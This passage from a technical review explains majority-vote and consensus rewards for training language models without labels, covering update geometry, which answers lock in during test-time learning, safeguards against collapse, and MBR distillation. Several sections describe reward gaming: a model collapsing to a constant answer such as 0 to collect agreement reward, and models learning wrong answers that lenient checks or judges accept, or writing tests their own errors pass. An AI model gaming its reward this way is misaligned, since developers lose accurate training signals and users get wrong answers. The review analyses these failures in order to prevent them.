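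Suppose 64 of the 256 problems in a batch have wrong labels. If their errors push the update in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times as large as a single error. If they all push it in the same direction, the sum is 64 times as large. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of problems, because it comes from what the problems have in common.

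To test this, Wilson and colleagues took five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and computed the update that each response would cause under majority rewards and under an answer key. They then measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. After they corrected for the noise from using a limited number of problems, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

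They also tried other rewards on the smallest model. In one test, they flipped some of the answer key's rewards at random. In another, they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
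| Answer key with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with more flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Estimates slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two rewards with 20.4% errors differ only in how the errors are distributed, but one produces an update in the right direction while the other's update is mostly misdirected. The estimate for the learned reward model was close to 1 but measurably below it, because the model favors certain kinds of response on every problem.

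Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with each reward, using 256 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. They tested it on MATH-500, which hardly overlaps with the training problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training with majority rewards, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

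Training with the answer key still gave a better model. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a single response by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for majority rewards, and the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by 9.9 points, compared with 2.6. Majority rewards mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer that it could previously reach by voting.

Wilson and colleagues analyzed only the first 20 steps, so these results don't contradict the collapses, which happened after hundreds. They note that the randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply after step 15. From step 3 to step 11, the errors of successive updates already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Only one model went through full training, and it belongs to a family that other researchers have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

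The explanation also requires that errors be specific to individual problems, that each batch contain enough different problems, and that training not return to the same ones until their errors accumulate. A model that answers 0 to everything completely violates the first condition, since it makes the same error on every problem. This suggests that majority rewards are fairly safe while a model's mistakes are varied but become dangerous once one mistake starts to spread across problems.

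### Which answer locks in

Test-time reinforcement learning returns to the same questions, so the protection explained above is weaker there. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to predict which answer each question will end up with. In the paper, a question has *locked in* when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the runs continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer ever overtook the one that had reached 95%.

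The outcome depends on a short race at the beginning. If two answers start close together, a few lucky votes can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of the law, each answer's score changes independently. The answer that starts in second place wins with a probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting probabilities of the two leading answers, $\eta$ is the effective size of each update, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. With two possible answers and eight samples per vote, $\bar\sigma$ works out to about 0.49. The table uses that value and $\eta = 0.02$.

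| Starting probabilities | Chance that the second answer wins |
|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 28% |
| 52% and 48% | 12% |
| 55% and 45% | 0.2% |

A correct answer that starts behind can therefore win by chance only if it is nearly tied. Larger updates make the outcome more random because each vote has more influence. With $\eta = 0.2$, the formula gives the second answer about an 18% chance of winning if it starts at 45%, although the formula is exact only in the limit of small updates.

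In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of a third answer can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. This can determine which of the two wins, even in favor of the one that starts slightly behind. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, they would have had to multiply the update size by 12 to 40 for their predictions to match the outcomes. They therefore measure how strongly the answers affect one another in the network before training starts.

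Tests of the full method used three models from two families on multiple-choice questions. Every prediction was fixed before training, and no constants were fitted to the results. The predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the same weights. The theory applies to answers that consist of a single token, such as an option letter, so it doesn't yet cover a model that reasons at length before answering.

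The law predicts which answer will win but not whether that answer is correct. It is mainly useful for identifying questions whose outcome is still open. On those questions, outside evidence such as a person's answer could make a difference at the start, but evidence that arrives after lock-in would have to overcome a probability of 95%.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled set was enough to choose when to stop. Early stopping keeps the gains made before the collapse, but it can't correct individual questions on which the model has already converged on a wrong answer.

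Training on easier problems delays the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with an answer key on the full set. They could pick the easy problems without labels by choosing those where the original model's samples agreed most. This works less well if the samples agree on wrong answers, which fixed models often do on hard science questions. The reward on the easy problems quickly reached about 0.9, which leaves little to gain from exploiting it, but they expect that longer training could still cause a collapse.

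A developer can also take the labels from an earlier model. If the original model votes once on every problem and the labels never change, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on the problems where the original majority was 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that training this way was much more stable than updating the labels at every step, and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues, however, report that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced far less of the useful update. The first finding is about accuracy over a long run, while the second is about the updates themselves. Fixed labels also can't improve as the model does, so their errors remain.

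In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in which the labels come from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one in training. They also tested agreement across rephrased questions, where the model's majority answer to the original question serves as the label for the reworded one, and vice versa. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

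| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Answer key | **82.6%** | 87.3% | **54.2%** | **17.2%** |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | **93.7%** | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |

Both versions beat the plain majority vote on three of the four tests and did slightly worse on AIME. They also beat the answer key on GSM8K, but some of the large gains there may have little to do with better reasoning. The original model solved 72% of the competition-style problems in MATH-500 but only 28% of the much easier grade-school problems in GSM8K. It could probably already solve many of the GSM8K problems and failed for another reason, such as the format of its answers.

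Neither version removes the incentive behind the collapse. A model that answers 0 to both the original question and the reworded one still earns full reward, and a slow teacher eventually copies the model in training. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these methods make such shortcuts harder to reach, and their training runs were more stable.

Checking answers with a tool changes the incentive, because agreement alone no longer earns a reward. In an example from He and colleagues, finding a formula for an integral is hard, but a program can check a proposed one by evaluating it at a few points. Other checks run code against tests or verify a formal proof. If a check rejects the wrong answer in the two-answer example, only the correct responses earn a reward, even though they are in the minority. A model that always answered 0 would fail the check on nearly every problem.

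There is still little evidence from long training runs. He et al. report that rewards based on the model's own verification of its answers kept improving the model without the usual collapse, but they call the result preliminary. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce them, as Lyu et al. found with language-model judges. Tests that a person wrote in advance are safer than tests the model writes, since the model could learn to write tests that its own errors pass.

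Preparing a model before reinforcement learning can also help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from majority rewards, but the base version improved if they first trained it on about 43,500 math problems with full, verified reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work. The gains were largest when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. This preparation requires correct solutions, so the method then depends on outside information.

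### Distilling MBR decoding

For text without a short final answer, a developer can train a model on outputs that MBR decoding selects. The aim is to get similar quality from one ordinary response without comparing samples each time.

In the chat study with Prometheus described earlier, Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own consensus. They sampled several outputs per prompt, scored them by MBR decoding with the judge, and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer high-scoring outputs to low-scoring ones. They then repeated the process with the updated model. The trained models with greedy decoding generally matched the original models with MBR decoding, and sometimes did better. The preference training on MBR-BoN choices followed the same approach for a single round.

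This differs from majority rewards in two ways. First, the labels stay fixed during a round, so the model can't affect them until the next round by making its samples more alike. Second, the judge stays the same and is given the prompt, so a stock reply to every prompt should score low even if all the samples agree on it. Using word overlap as the utility function would remove the second protection, because identical outputs always match perfectly.

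However, training builds the judge's errors into the model. If Prometheus overrates a style, each round makes that style more common in the model's outputs and in the next round's pseudo-references. Training against BLEURT produced the hotel sentence described earlier. Wu and colleagues' results also rely on model graders, so they can't rule out a milder version of this problem. A developer should repeat the earlier tests with an unrelated judge or human raters between rounds, and keep the previous model if the new one fails them.
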